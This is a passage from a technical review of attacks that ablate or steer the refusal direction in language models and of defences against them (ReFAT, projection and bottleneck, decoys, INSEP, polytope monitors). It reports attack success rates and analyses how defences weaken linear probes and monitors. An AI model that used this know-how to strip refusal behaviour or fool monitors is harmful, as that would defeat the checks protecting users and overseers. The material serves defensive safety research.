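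Yu and colleagues trained and tested ReFAT against ablation of the same kind of direction, a difference in means. Wollschläger and colleagues found many other directions that control refusal, and an attacker could search a ReFAT-trained model for those. Even so, ReFAT suggests that the weakness comes from depending on one direction rather than from having one that a probe can read.

### Do wider models have more linear concepts?

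In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Abdullaev and Nguyen (2025) attribute more of the vulnerability to linearity itself. Larger models generally have activations with more dimensions. They argue that the extra dimensions let a model represent abstract concepts such as safety along linear directions, which attackers exploit. On this view, scaling up a model makes it both more capable and easier to steer into harmful answers.

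They tested emotion first because the smallest models they wanted to include had no safety-trained version. They collected prompts describing pleasant events, such as a message from a crush, and unpleasant ones, such as a friend who fails to turn up. The two kinds of prompt formed separate clusters in the last layer of two models with more than 3,000 dimensions, but the clusters overlapped in models with 896 and 1,600 dimensions. Linear probes trained to distinguish the two kinds were also clearly more accurate on new prompts in models with more than 2,000 dimensions than in smaller ones.

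These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of width because the models come from different families and also differ in depth, parameter count and training data, any of which could make a concept easier to read. The cluster plots are weaker evidence than the probes because they show only the two directions in which activations vary most, which may not be the directions that separate the classes. For example, harmful and harmless prompts appeared mixed in Teo and colleagues' plots of safety in Gemma until they added a third direction to the plots.

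### What the bound on linear classifiers implies

Teo and colleagues support their claim with a result from learning theory about Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best classifier in a family can match labels chosen by coin flips. Take N activations x₁, …, x_N and give each a random label sᵢ of +1 or −1. Let the family contain every weighted sum w·x whose weight vector has length at most L. The complexity is the average, over all the coin flips, of the highest value that any allowed w can reach for

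(1/N) Σ sᵢ (w·xᵢ)

The best w points along the vector Σ sᵢxᵢ, so the highest value is L/N times that vector's length. The random signs make the cross terms cancel on average, which means the average length is at most the square root of Σ‖xᵢ‖². If each of an activation's D coordinates follows a normal distribution with variance one, ‖xᵢ‖² is about D, and the sum over N activations is about ND. The complexity is therefore at most about

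L√(ND) / N = L√(D/N)

For L = 1 and N = 256, this gives 4 when D = 4,096 and 2 when D = 1,024. Teo and colleagues infer that with fewer dimensions, linear classifiers will do worse, a concept that used to lie along one direction will spread over several, and an attacker will struggle to find a good steering direction.

The inference doesn't follow from the bound. A more complex family of classifiers is better at fitting random labels, so higher complexity mainly means more ways to separate one batch of prompts by accident. Brugere and colleagues warn of the same problem with probes in high dimensions. An accidental direction will fail on new prompts, and ablating it will probably do little to the model. Extra dimensions can even make the attack harder when the attacker has a fixed set of prompts. In the earlier calculation, the squared error of the estimated direction was 2Dσ²/n, so doubling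 D without widening the gap doubles the number of prompts needed for the same error.

L√(D/N) is also an upper limit, so a wide model's complexity may be far below it. The limit applies only to how well weighted sums can sort a set of activations, whereas the success of steering depends on how later layers respond to the change.

One of Teo and colleagues' results counts against the idea that a simple linear form makes a constraint easier to attack. They steered Qwen2-0.5B, a small model in which harmful and harmless prompts are less cleanly separated, and it then refused only 1% of harmful prompts. That was fewer than any of the three 7-billion-parameter models they attacked in the same way. The small model's weaker linear structure did not protect it from the attack, though a model this small may refuse less firmly to begin with.

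Other evidence on scale is mixed. In Li and colleagues' steering experiments, the same overlap with the refusal direction changed jailbreak success more in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model than in the 14- and 7-billion ones, and had no clear effect in the 3-billion one. However, they did not scale the added vectors to a common length, so longer vectors in the larger models may explain part of the trend. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the reverse in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, where steering had less effect on the larger models' answers to multiple-choice questions about refusal. They fitted an exponential curve with three free constants to this decline using only three model sizes, so the curve is weak evidence about other sizes.

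*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) reports that steering, averaged over many behaviours, had the same peak effect on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as on an 8-billion one, but the larger model needed stronger steering to reach it. If refusal works the same way, large models better resist steering of a fixed strength but offer little protection against an attacker who can increase the strength. This may reconcile some of the conflicting results.

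### Two defences that blur the linear form

Teo and colleagues' defences are more informative than their theory, because the researchers change how models represent safety and then measure the effect on both attacks and probes. The first defence is a random projection inside the attention layers. In attention, each token's activation produces a query and a key, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much information passes between them. Several units called heads do this in parallel. The defence multiplies the queries and keys of one head by a random matrix that shortens them, in Llama 2 from 128 numbers to 64. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that a suitable random projection can roughly preserve the distances between points, so the dot products should stay about the same. The researchers then train the model on 256 harmful prompts paired with refusals,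 while keeping its outputs close to the original model's.

The second defence is a linear bottleneck. After the model's first layer, it compresses each activation x to K numbers and expands it again,

σ(x W_down W_up)

where σ is a non-linear function applied to each coordinate. For Llama 2, K is 2,048, half the usual length. Training uses both harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with the original model's answers.

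The attack pushes activations against the refusal direction on harmful prompts and along it on harmless ones, so a successful attack makes the model answer harmful prompts and refuse harmless ones. Without an attack or a defence, Llama 2 7B refused 97% of harmful prompts, Gemma 1.1 7B refused 92% and Qwen2 7B refused 99%. The table gives Teo and colleagues' results under attack and the drawbacks of each defence. The SQL score measures how closely the model's database queries match reference answers, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

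| Model | Defence | Harmful prompts refused under steering | Harmless prompts refused under steering | Harmless prompts refused without attack | SQL score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3% | 100% | 0% | 14.3 | 24.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | Projection | 94% | 63% | 28% | 6.9 | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Bottleneck | 95% | 30% | 0% | 14.3 | 21.1% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | None | 41% | 62% | 0% | 88.2 | 50.6% |
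| Gemma 1.1 7B | Projection | 90% | 55% | 25% | 7.3 | 14.8% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | Bottleneck | 82% | 41% | 7% | 73.9 | 45.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | None | 11% | 91% | 1% | 96.8 | 82.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | Projection | 89% | 76% | 12% | 82.5 | 27.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | Bottleneck | 23% | 74% | 3% | 14.3 | 27.8% |

The bottleneck in Llama 2 gave the best result. The model refused nearly all harmful prompts under attack, still answered most harmless ones, and lost only about three points on GSM8K. The same defence mostly failed in Qwen2, where the attacked model refused only 23% of harmful prompts and its SQL score collapsed. The projection stopped all three models from complying with harmful requests, but it ruined their performance in mathematics and made Llama 2 and Gemma refuse about a quarter of harmless prompts even without an attack.

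Some of the protection may come from a general tendency to refuse, which would make a model harder to push into compliance whatever its internal geometry. Extra refusal training alone also helped Llama 2, which refused 66% of harmful prompts under steering when trained with the same recipe but without the projection. That training doesn't account for all of the protection, since under the same control Gemma refused 37% and Qwen2 14%, far below the results with the projection.

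The number of dimensions is probably not what matters. An attacker steers the residual stream, and in the projected models that stream is as wide as before, because the projection shortens only the queries and keys of one head. In the bottleneck models, every layer after the first can again write to all the dimensions. The choice of head also made a large difference, even with the same number of dimensions removed. Llama 2 refused 94% of harmful prompts under attack with the projection in the first head and 55% with it in the seventeenth. Perhaps the defences work mainly by disrupting the model and forcing it to relearn refusal in another form.

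### What the defences cost a monitor

Teo and colleagues also trained linear probes to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in the original and defended models. In Llama 2 and Gemma, the probes were less accurate after either defence. This is direct evidence that making a constraint harder to attack can make it harder to read. The bottleneck's effect in Llama 2 was fairly selective. In plots of the model's activations, harmful and harmless prompts mixed, but truthfulness and emotion still appeared as separate clusters.

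The result for Qwen2 complicates this. The projection raised refusal of harmful prompts under steering from 11% to 89%, yet probe accuracy fell only slightly in the defended versions, so most of the gain in robustness did little harm to monitoring.

The probes were also limited because they read only the last layer at the last token of the prompt, while a real monitor can use whichever layer and token work best. Zhao and colleagues found the harm signal at an earlier token, the end of the user's instruction, so the signal might still be intact in the defended models at an earlier token or layer.

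A developer who blurs the separation between safe and harmful prompts may make a model worse at refusing the right requests, as well as harder to monitor. Haldar and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM Safety Alignment Is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* that training on examples of compliance and refusal separates the two groups of prompts more strongly and also makes models safer. They found that the distance between the groups was a statistically significant indicator of a model's safety. This is compatible with the argument about ablation, because a model can be safe in ordinary use and still easy to edit.

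These experiments also complicate the idea that low-dimensional constraints are simple. The "dimensionality" in Teo and colleagues' title is the width of the whole activation space, not the steering dimensionality of refusal. Their defences reduced the dimensions available to part of the model, and the encoding of safety became less linear. A single direction can therefore control a constraint in a wide model but fail to capture one in a narrower model.

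Blurring the direction did not make prompt attacks less successful. GCG succeeded on 42% of prompts for the original Llama 2, 43% with the bottleneck and 53% with the projection. GCG follows the gradient of the model's output, so it can exploit whatever makes the model refuse, linear or not. ReFAT roughly halved GCG's success rate on Llama 3. The comparison is loose because the models and test prompts differ, but giving a model other grounds for refusing seems to protect it more broadly than hiding the grounds it already has. ReFAT's training loss also has no term that pushes harmful and harmless activations together, so this kind of defence might preserve the signal that a monitor uses.

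## Can refusal be made hard to remove and stay readable?

The projection and bottleneck defences made refusal harder to remove by steering, but in Llama 2 and Gemma they also made harmful requests harder for a probe to detect. Three other defences for open-weight models try to stop ablation while keeping harmful requests distinguishable from harmless ones. One changes the wording of refusals, and another plants a false signal for the attacker to delete. The third, INSEP, removes the difference between harmful and harmless requests only along the direction that attackers usually estimate.

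### Longer refusals

Chat models tend to refuse with the same few phrases, such as "I cannot provide". Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that this uniformity gives refusal a compact signature that is easy to find and delete. They used GPT-4o to write longer refusals for 4,289 harmful prompts. Each refusal describes the topic neutrally, declines to help, then explains what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on these refusals, mixed with 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and then ablated the refusal direction.

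After ablation, models with this training still refused 91% to 97% of 550 harmful questions, compared with 14% to 21% for models without it. A second judge gave slightly different figures, with a low of 89% for the trained models.

Ablation also did more damage to the retrained models. Llama 2 lost almost five points on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with less than one point without the defence, and 11% of its answers became incoherent. This may deter an attacker who wants a capable model, but it also makes the refusal figures harder to interpret. The judge sorted answers into safe and unsafe, and garbled text is rarely unsafe, so some apparent refusals may be incoherent answers.

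Abu Shairah and colleagues argue that their training spreads the refusal signal over many directions, so that removing one (ablation) leaves most of the signal in place. Their evidence is the distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In the smallest Qwen model, ablation shortened this distance by 38% before the training and by 13% after it. The Llama 2 results fit the explanation less well, because distance alone can't account for them. After ablation, the averages were farther apart in the ordinary model (83 units) than in the retrained one (61 units), yet the ordinary model refused 21% of the harmful questions and the retrained one refused 93%.

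The timing of the refusal might explain it better. A retrained model starts its reply to a harmful request with an overview of the topic, much as it would for a harmless question, and declines only later. Activations at the end of the prompt may therefore contain little information about refusing, and a direction estimated from them would miss the mechanism behind refusal. If so, a monitor that reads the same activations would also struggle to predict a refusal, though it might still detect the harmful topic. The distances are not enough to test this explanation, because they don't measure how widely activations scatter around each average.

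### A decoy for the attacker

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, leave the refusal direction where it is and corrupt the attacker's estimate of it. They pick a few neurons that contribute little to the model's output and rewrite their weights. Let a be the projection of such a neuron's input on the refusal direction. The rewritten neuron then adds this to the residual stream:

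sβa² · sigmoid(βa) · u

Here u is a direction orthogonal to the refusal direction, and s and β are positive constants. The sigmoid is near 0 when a is strongly negative and near 1 when a is strongly positive. The decoy is therefore weak on most harmless prompts and grows with the square of the refusal signal on harmful ones.

Suppose the defence leaves the harmful and harmless averages 4 units apart along the refusal direction and 32 units apart along the decoy direction u. The difference-in-means direction then has a cosine of 4/√(4² + 32²) = 0.12 with the refusal direction, so an attacker who ablates it removes almost entirely the decoy. Muhamed and colleagues prove a similar bound for attackers who remove several directions at once. The removed directions overlap little with refusal as long as the decoy is strong in every one of them.

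A low cosine is not enough by itself. Attacks succeeded 92% of the time against a linear decoy, which rises in fixed proportion to the refusal signal. The two always appear in the same ratio, here 4 to 32, so they form a single direction, and ablating it removes both. With a squared decoy, the ratio changes with the strength of the refusal signal. If ablation in earlier layers halves that signal, the decoy falls to a quarter, and the two components become 2 and 8, rather than the 2 and 16 a linear decoy would give. Ablating the attacker's direction then leaves about one of the two units of refusal. Real models have many layers and many decoys, but this is probably part of the reason the squared version works.

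On Llama 3 8B, the decoys cut the success rate of standard ablation from 85.1% to 1.8%. They kept the rate below 10% in all six model families that Muhamed and colleagues compared. Each optimisation run takes about two minutes on a single GPU, and the defended Llama loses 1.3 points on MMLU. The decoys also cut the success rate of Heretic, a public tool that searches automatically for weight edits, from 89% to 18%.

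The decoys were much less effective when the attacker kept re-estimating the direction on the defended model. Over eight rounds, the attack's success rate peaked at 65%, compared with 73% for the undefended model. By then, the attack had also reduced the model's quality, lowering its MT-Bench score from 7.7 to 6.2. Defences that retrain the whole model did little better, with peaks of 60% for ReFAT and 58% for the strongest defence in the comparison. *Fool's Gold* (2026) assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusal, and proposes altering the content that the model produces afterwards.

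The decoys probably don't make monitoring harder. The rewritten neurons depend on the refusal direction, so it has to stay readable, and a defender who recorded it beforehand can keep using it. The decoys are also large shifts that appear mainly on harmful prompts, which should make those prompts easier to detect. These are inferences from the design, since Muhamed and colleagues measured attack success and usefulness rather than probe accuracy.

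If the inference is right, the defender has kept a simple, readable constraint and gained protection by knowing something the attacker does not. In the middle layers of three models, the attacker's first estimate had a cosine similarity close to zero with the true refusal direction. The repeated attacks suggest this advantage fades.

### Removing the difference along one direction

INSEP goes after the statistic on which ablation relies. At each layer, Brugere and colleagues estimate the difference-in-means direction r from a batch of harmful and harmless prompts, then project every activation on it to get p = h·r. They define the separability of the two groups as

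d = (average p on harmful − average p on harmless)² / (variance of p on harmful + variance of p on harmless)

For example, a gap of 2 with a variance of 0.25 in each group gives d = 4/0.5 = 8. The model can lower d by moving the averages closer together or by increasing the variance within each group. Scaling down all its activations leaves d unchanged, because the top and bottom of the fraction shrink by the same factor.

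A model could reach d = 0 by losing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests altogether, and it would then stop refusing correctly. Three further terms in the training loss guard against this:

L = λ_d · d/d₀ + λ_r · R + λ_c · C + λ_p · P

Here d₀ is the separability before training, so the first term starts at λ_d. R is the negative log-probability of the original model's refusals on harmful prompts, and C is the same quantity for that model's answers to harmless prompts. P rewards refusing after the reply has begun with words of agreement such as "Sure, here is". The default weights are 4, 4, 2 and 2.

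Training adjusts a small add-on to the weights for 150 steps. At each step, the method draws 128 prompts of each kind, keeps the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart, and lowers d at the layer where it is highest. It also recomputes r at every step, so training keeps reducing whatever gap remains, even if the gap has moved.

Brugere and colleagues contrast INSEP with concept erasure, an older family of methods that removes every linear trace of a concept from the activations. They argue that erasing the linear trace of refusal would also remove the refusal behaviour, while INSEP keeps the behaviour and forces the model to base it on something else.

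### Why low harm is not enough

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with rival defences by testing seven defences against five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edit the weights, and the fifth forces the model's reply to begin with agreement. A classifier scored the attacked models' answers to forbidden requests from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully compliant).

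This harm score has an obvious flaw. A model that produces gibberish, dodges every question or refuses everything does no harm, so a defence can do well by breaking the model. The benchmark therefore ranks defences by a composite:

(1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU)

Coherence is the share of answers that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that address the question. Over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. Taking the smallest of the three behavioural scores means that a defence that makes the model useless can't score well just because the text is fluent.

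Latent adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand perturbations of its activations, would rank first on Llama-3.2-1B if harm were the only measure. Its average harm was 0.003, compared with 0.088 for INSEP. But it also made the model refuse 87% of harmless prompts and lowered MMLU accuracy from 46.7% to 30.9%. Its composite score is therefore 0.997 × 0.132 × 0.66 = 0.087, compared with 0.833 for INSEP.

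Another example is AMRA, which Truong (2026) describes in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* as a weight edit that replaces the activations behind refusal with random stand-ins and adjusts later layers to compensate. Truong reports that it raised refusal after ablation by about 2 points on Llama 3 8B and 15 points on Gemma 2 9B, and that Gemma lost more usefulness. When Brugere and colleagues applied AMRA to the smaller Gemma 2 2B, harm fell to 0.007, but only 17% of the answers addressed the question.

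The table gives averages over the eight models, except for AMRA, which is averaged over seven because it doesn't work with one model's design. The last column assumes that the attacker uses the most effective of the five attacks on each model. Like ReFAT, ART trains the model to keep refusing after ablation. Representation rerouting pushes activations on harmful prompts away from their usual values, and Booster protects against harmful fine-tuning.

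| Defence | Average harm | Composite | Composite under the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

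INSEP has a large lead, which holds even without the forced-agreement attack that it is explicitly trained to resist. The other defences' scores should be read more cautiously, because Brugere and colleagues designed both INSEP and the benchmark, and had to rebuild ReFAT, ART and AMRA from published descriptions. In their tests, ReFAT does worse than no defence at all, whereas Muhamed and colleagues found that standard ablation succeeded only 4.4% of the time against a released ReFAT version of Llama 3 8B. The rebuilt version may be weaker. But Heretic broke the released version 85% of the time, so ReFAT's poor result against a wider set of attacks is not entirely surprising.

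Part of INSEP's score also comes from ordinary refusal training. When Brugere and colleagues removed the separability term from the loss on Qwen2.5 7B, the composite score fell from 0.88 to 0.71, still well above the undefended model's 0.47. The separability term helped most against weight edits. Without it, harm rose from 0.05 to 0.38 under difference-in-means ablation and from 0.08 to 0.44 under Heretic.

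### One direction goes blank and another does not

A defence that makes harmful and harmless activations hard to tell apart might also make monitoring harder. Brugere and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B by estimating two directions at layer 8: the difference in means and the best linear separator, which accounts for the scatter of the activations. They scored both directions on new prompts, and also ablated each one and measured the resulting harm.

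| Measurement | Original model | With INSEP |
|---|---|---|
| AUC along the difference-in-means direction | 0.997 | 0.488 |
| AUC along the best linear separator | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Harm after ablating the difference-in-means direction | 0.540 | 0.032 |
| Harm after ablating the best linear separator | 0.395 | 0.036 |

After INSEP, the direction that attackers estimate is no better than chance at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the best linear separator still does so almost perfectly. Ablating either direction does not stop the model from refusing. The result held in three other training runs, where the AUC was between 0.53 and 0.59 for the direction attackers estimate and at least 0.997 for the best separator.

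In the original model, the best separator detected harmful prompts slightly better than the difference-in-means direction, but ablating the separator did less to unlock harmful answers. A monitor and an attacker would therefore prefer different directions even before any defence is applied.

### A two-axis example

The two AUCs may seem contradictory, but two axes are enough to produce them. Suppose harmful and harmless activations differ on average by 0.1 on the first axis, where each group has a spread (standard deviation) of 1.33. On the second axis they differ by only 0.05, but the spread is 0.01. If both groups follow normal distributions, the AUC along any direction is

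Φ(gap / (√2 × spread))

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value.

The difference in means is (0.1, 0.05), which gives a unit direction of (0.894, 0.447). The means are 0.112 apart along this direction. The spread is √(0.894² × 1.33² + 0.447² × 0.01²) = 1.19, nearly all of it from the noisy first axis. The AUC is Φ(0.112 / 1.68) = Φ(0.066), or about 0.53.

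The best linear separator divides each gap by the square of its spread, which gives weights of 0.1/1.33² = 0.057 and 0.05/0.01² = 500. The first axis therefore contributes almost nothing. Along the second axis, the gap is five times the spread, so the AUC is Φ(5/√2) = Φ(3.54), above 0.999.

The first axis resembles what INSEP did to the real model. Over the 150 training steps, the gap along the attacked direction shrank from 2.13 to 0.09, and the spread grew from 0.39 to 1.33. Much of the loss of separability therefore came from the increased spread, and a probe that accounts for spread can work around it.

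The example does not explain why refusal survives ablation. The line between the two averages lies exactly along the difference-in-means direction, so ablating that direction moves the averages together on both axes. It also mixes some of the first axis's noise into the second. If refusal depended on the second axis at that layer, the attack would therefore disturb it. The real model went on refusing, so its refusal probably depends on something else, such as other layers, other token positions or a non-linear combination of coordinates. Brugere and colleagues also conclude that refusal must depend on some structure that these edits do not reach, but they did not identify it.

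### What a monitor can still read

The surviving signal seems to come from the content of the prompt rather than from the decision to refuse. Brugere and colleagues found that the best separator's direction already distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts at the first layer of the original model, before the model could have computed a response. Ablating such a direction should have little effect on refusal, which is what happens after INSEP.

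INSEP made refusal much harder to ablate but left harmful prompts linearly separable from harmless ones, so a linear classifier could still detect harmful requests. This is evidence against the claim that constraints which are hard to remove must also be hard to monitor.

The probe's result is less encouraging if the probe detects only vocabulary. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions about topics far from those of the harmful prompts, so vocabulary alone might separate the two groups. That would fit with the signal being present at the first layer, and a simple text filter could then do nearly as well as the probe. A harder test would include harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process in Linux, and harmful requests in innocent wording. Brugere and colleagues used harmless prompts that sound dangerous to measure over-refusal but not separability.

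Some of the loss also doesn't show up in the AUC. The distance between the two averages, measured in units of spread along the best separator, fell from 18.6 in the original model to 4.7 after the standard training and 2.7 after six times as much. The AUC barely moved because it is already close to 1 at a distance of about 5, but much rarer errors matter when a monitor is in use. If the scores followed normal distributions, a threshold that wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 10,000 would catch practically every harmful prompt at a distance of 18.6, about 83% at 4.7 and only 15% at 2.7. These figures are rough because the real scores are not exactly normal, but they suggest that INSEP removed much of the monitor's safety margin even though the AUC stayed at 0.999.

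Detecting a harmful request is also different from predicting whether the model will refuse it. A company that hosts a model would like to do both, because the requests that most need attention are those that look harmful and that the model is about to answer. INSEP trains on the last token of the prompt, where Zhao, Huang and colleagues found the refusal signal, so it may have disturbed that signal but not the harm signal at the end of the user's instruction.

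The AUC of 0.999 doesn't show whether the probe detects the model's decision to refuse or only the prompt's topic. It was measured on harmful and harmless prompts, and the model refuses most of the former and answers most of the latter, so a probe that had learned only the topic would score just as well. Researchers could separate the two by testing whether a probe can predict which harmful prompts the defended model refuses and which it answers. If the probe failed, INSEP would have hidden refusal from monitors as well as from attackers.

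Some trace of the decision to refuse has to remain near the output, because the last layer's activation determines the next token's probabilities through a map that is linear apart from a rescaling step. If the model is about to begin its reply with "I cannot", a linear probe on that layer should detect this. But the probe gives hardly any more warning than reading the first word of the reply, and a model trained on extended refusals would not begin with those words. It is more useful to test whether a probe can predict refusal from earlier layers.

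### Attackers who adapt to INSEP

INSEP's resistance is most credible against attackers who estimate the difference in means, because INSEP trains against that attack. The resistance extends fairly well to new prompts. When the attacker estimated the direction from an unrelated set of prompts, the AUC along it rose to 0.65, but harm stayed at 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the undefended model. The resistance extends less well to other token positions. An attacker who could choose among the last five positions raised INSEP's worst-case harm on the 1-billion-parameter Llama to 0.33. Training on all five positions, in a longer run, reduced this to 0.13.

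The attack that was most often strongest against INSEP removes several local directions instead of one, and its average harm across the eight models was only 0.11. But protection varied between models, and on Mistral 7B harm was between 0.27 and 0.37 after each of the four weight edits. INSEP also raised over-refusal on Phi-4 from 10% to 22% of harmless prompts.

Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises a direction directly on the defended model. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that such a search can find refusal directions that barely affect the difference in means, and INSEP's loss does not rule them out. The benchmark also left out the repeated re-estimation that raised attack success against decoys from almost nothing to 65%. An attacker who re-estimates the direction would still have some signal to use against INSEP, because directions estimated from separate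 sets of prompts in the defended model had an average cosine of about 0.8 with one another, down from 0.99. The small difference in means that remains is therefore not just noise.

The benchmark provides evidence of robustness in models with up to 14 billion parameters, but the separability measurements come only from a model with 1 billion. Larger models may have more refusal directions for a search to find, but also more redundant signals for a monitor to read, so it is hard to guess whether they would also combine low harm with high readability.

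An attacker can also retrain the model instead of targeting directions. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the same small Llama had a harm score of 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without it, and none of the other defences did much better.

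## Why is a complex constraint harder to monitor?

After INSEP, a linear probe could still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones in a 1-billion-parameter Llama. Another defence might leave the two groups separable only by a curved boundary or by several linear tests used together. A more flexible monitor could still detect the difference, but it would need more labelled examples and could raise more false alarms. It would also be harder to understand and correct.

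### Why a perfect training score proves nothing

Suppose a developer has 400 labelled prompts, and the model's activation vector for each prompt contains 4,096 numbers. A linear probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers, counting the constant. Fitting it to the labels means solving 400 equations with 4,097 unknowns, which is almost always possible. Even if the developer assigned the labels by coin flips, some hyperplane (the flat boundary where a probe's score equals its threshold) would still put every prompt on the correct side. That probe would be right half the time on new prompts.

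Curved boundaries make overfitting much easier. A probe that also weighs every square and every product of two coordinates has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers, so it could fit random labels on millions of prompts. In practice, linear probes often work with a few hundred examples, because real harmful and harmless prompts lie far apart and the usual training methods favour such large differences over accidental ones. But the training score cannot show whether a probe has learned a real difference or an accidental one.

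Testing a monitor on held-out prompts exposes accidental boundaries, but confirming that errors are rare requires a large test set. A monitor that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts could still have a false-alarm rate of about 1%. We would need about 30,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms to be fairly confident that the rate is below one in 10,000.

Held-out prompts from the same collection share its vocabulary, so a probe also needs a shifted test, with prompts that differ in a known way. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) trained a classifier that saw only which words and word pairs a prompt contained. It detected toxic prompts with an AUC of 0.904, which fell to 0.706 when toxic and harmless test prompts used similar words. The AUC of an activation probe, trained on one Qwen model and transferred to a smaller one, fell from 0.951 to 0.852. For jailbreaks,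 removing every test prompt that contained any of the 50 most predictive words left no jailbreaks to test on. These results support the worry that the probe used on INSEP detected mostly vocabulary.

Lee and Kondor also measured how extra flexibility can make a detector worse. They tried to detect whether a subject and verb agree in number, using 60 scores that linear probes had computed from the two words. Agreement depends on a product, because two singulars match and so do two plurals. In a 410-million-parameter model, a weighted sum of the scores reached an AUC of 0.755, and a full quadratic, with all the squares and products, reached 0.872. A restricted quadratic did best, at 0.955. It multiplies two weighted sums of the scores and adds a linear term, so it has 184 adjustable numbers instead of the full quadratic's 1,891. The full quadratic scored at least 0.995 on its training data,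 so it had mostly learned chance patterns in that data.

### Many tests raise many false alarms

A polytope monitor needs only one of its linear tests to fire, so it collects the false alarms of all of them. Suppose each of 16 tests wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, independently of the others. A harmless prompt gets past all of them with probability 0.99¹⁶ = 0.85, so the monitor wrongly flags about 15%. To hold the total at 1%, the developer has to reduce each test's rate to

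1 − 0.99^(1/16) = 0.00063

or about 0.06%.

Setting a test's threshold to allow fewer false alarms makes it miss more harmful prompts. Suppose scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and a certain kind of harmful prompt raises the average score on one test by 3. That test catches about 75% of these prompts when its threshold allows 1% false alarms, but only about 41% when it allows 0.06%.

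Tests that read the same activation are rarely independent. If a monitor raises an alarm when any of its 16 tests fires, and each test has a 1% false-alarm rate, the overall rate can range from 1%, when all the tests fire on the same harmless prompts, to 16%, when no two ever fire together. If the test scores are normally distributed, the overall rate is about 9% when every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and about 3% when the correlation is 0.9. A developer who assumes independence may therefore set the thresholds too strictly, and would do better to measure the false-alarm rate of the whole monitor.

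Correlation between tests also has a drawback, because tests that always flag the same prompts catch the same harmful ones. Ideally, the tests would wrongly flag the same harmless prompts but catch different kinds of harm, though nothing guarantees this.

False alarms accumulate over tokens too. If a monitor has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each token, it will flag 18% of harmless 200-token answers at least once.

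### How a polytope monitor learns its facets

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, developed a polytope monitor for language models. Its flat sides are called facets. Facet k has a direction φₖ and a threshold ξₖ, and an activation counts as safe only if

φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ

for every k. Here f is a list of 16,384 features that a small learned layer, the concept encoder, computes from the activation, much as an SAE's encoder does.

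Training requires only examples labelled safe or unsafe. Each safe example adds this penalty for every facet:

max(0, κ + φₖ · f − ξₖ)

The penalty disappears only when the example lies inside the facet by a margin of at least κ. An unsafe example has to lie outside just one facet, so it adds a penalty only for the facet assigned to it:

max(0, κ − φₖ · f + ξₖ)

The method first assigns each unsafe example to the facet it violates most. If most of the examples go to a few facets, it randomly reassigns some to other facets that they also violate. Different facets can therefore learn different kinds of harm without anyone naming those kinds.

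To see what the facets had learned, Chen and colleagues compared them with the 14 harm categories in BeaverTails, a dataset of labelled questions and answers. Without the concept encoder, one facet tracked eight categories almost equally well. With it, a strong match between a facet and a category more often stood alone. When they masked words in texts about child abuse, one facet responded most to bullying, another to kidnapping and a third to sexual content. Many facets almost never activated.

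The extra facets improved overall detection only slightly. On all the BeaverTails data, a single facet classified 81.2% of examples correctly for Llama 2 7B, and the full polytope classified 82.2% correctly. An ordinary neural network of similar size reached 83.9%. The gains were larger in some categories, such as misinformation, where accuracy rose from 55% with one facet to 75.5% with ten. But some of the poor results with one facet look like failed training. On animal abuse, one facet did no better than guessing in any of five runs for Ministral 8B, but reached 93.5% accuracy for a much smaller Qwen model.

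The encoder transforms the model's activations before any facet is applied, so even a single facet is not a plain linear probe. A boundary that is flat in the encoder's features can be curved in the model's activation space.

The polytope was more useful for controlling the model than for detecting harm. Chen and colleagues used it to edit activations as the model wrote, without changing the model's weights. Whenever an activation fell outside the polytope, they replaced it with a nearby one inside. Across nine attacks, this cut the average success rate from 12.9% to 0.3% for Llama 2, from 55.8% to 3.3% for Ministral and from 27.6% to 11.8% for Qwen2 1.5B, with almost no change in MMLU scores. They had trained the polytopes on examples of the three most effective attacks on each model, which made the test easier. Ministral's edited answers were also often incoherent under attack, so some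 may have counted as safe only because they made no sense.

A plain neural network classified Llama 2's activations more accurately than the polytope did (97% versus 91%), but steering with it gave weaker protection against attack. The GCG attack still succeeded on 27% of prompts when the researchers steered with the network, compared with 0.4% when they steered with the polytope.

A blunter response, replacing any flagged token with "Sorry", lowered Ministral's MMLU score from 63.4% to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The other two models lost less than two points. Accumulated false alarms could explain Ministral's drop, but so could a badly placed threshold.

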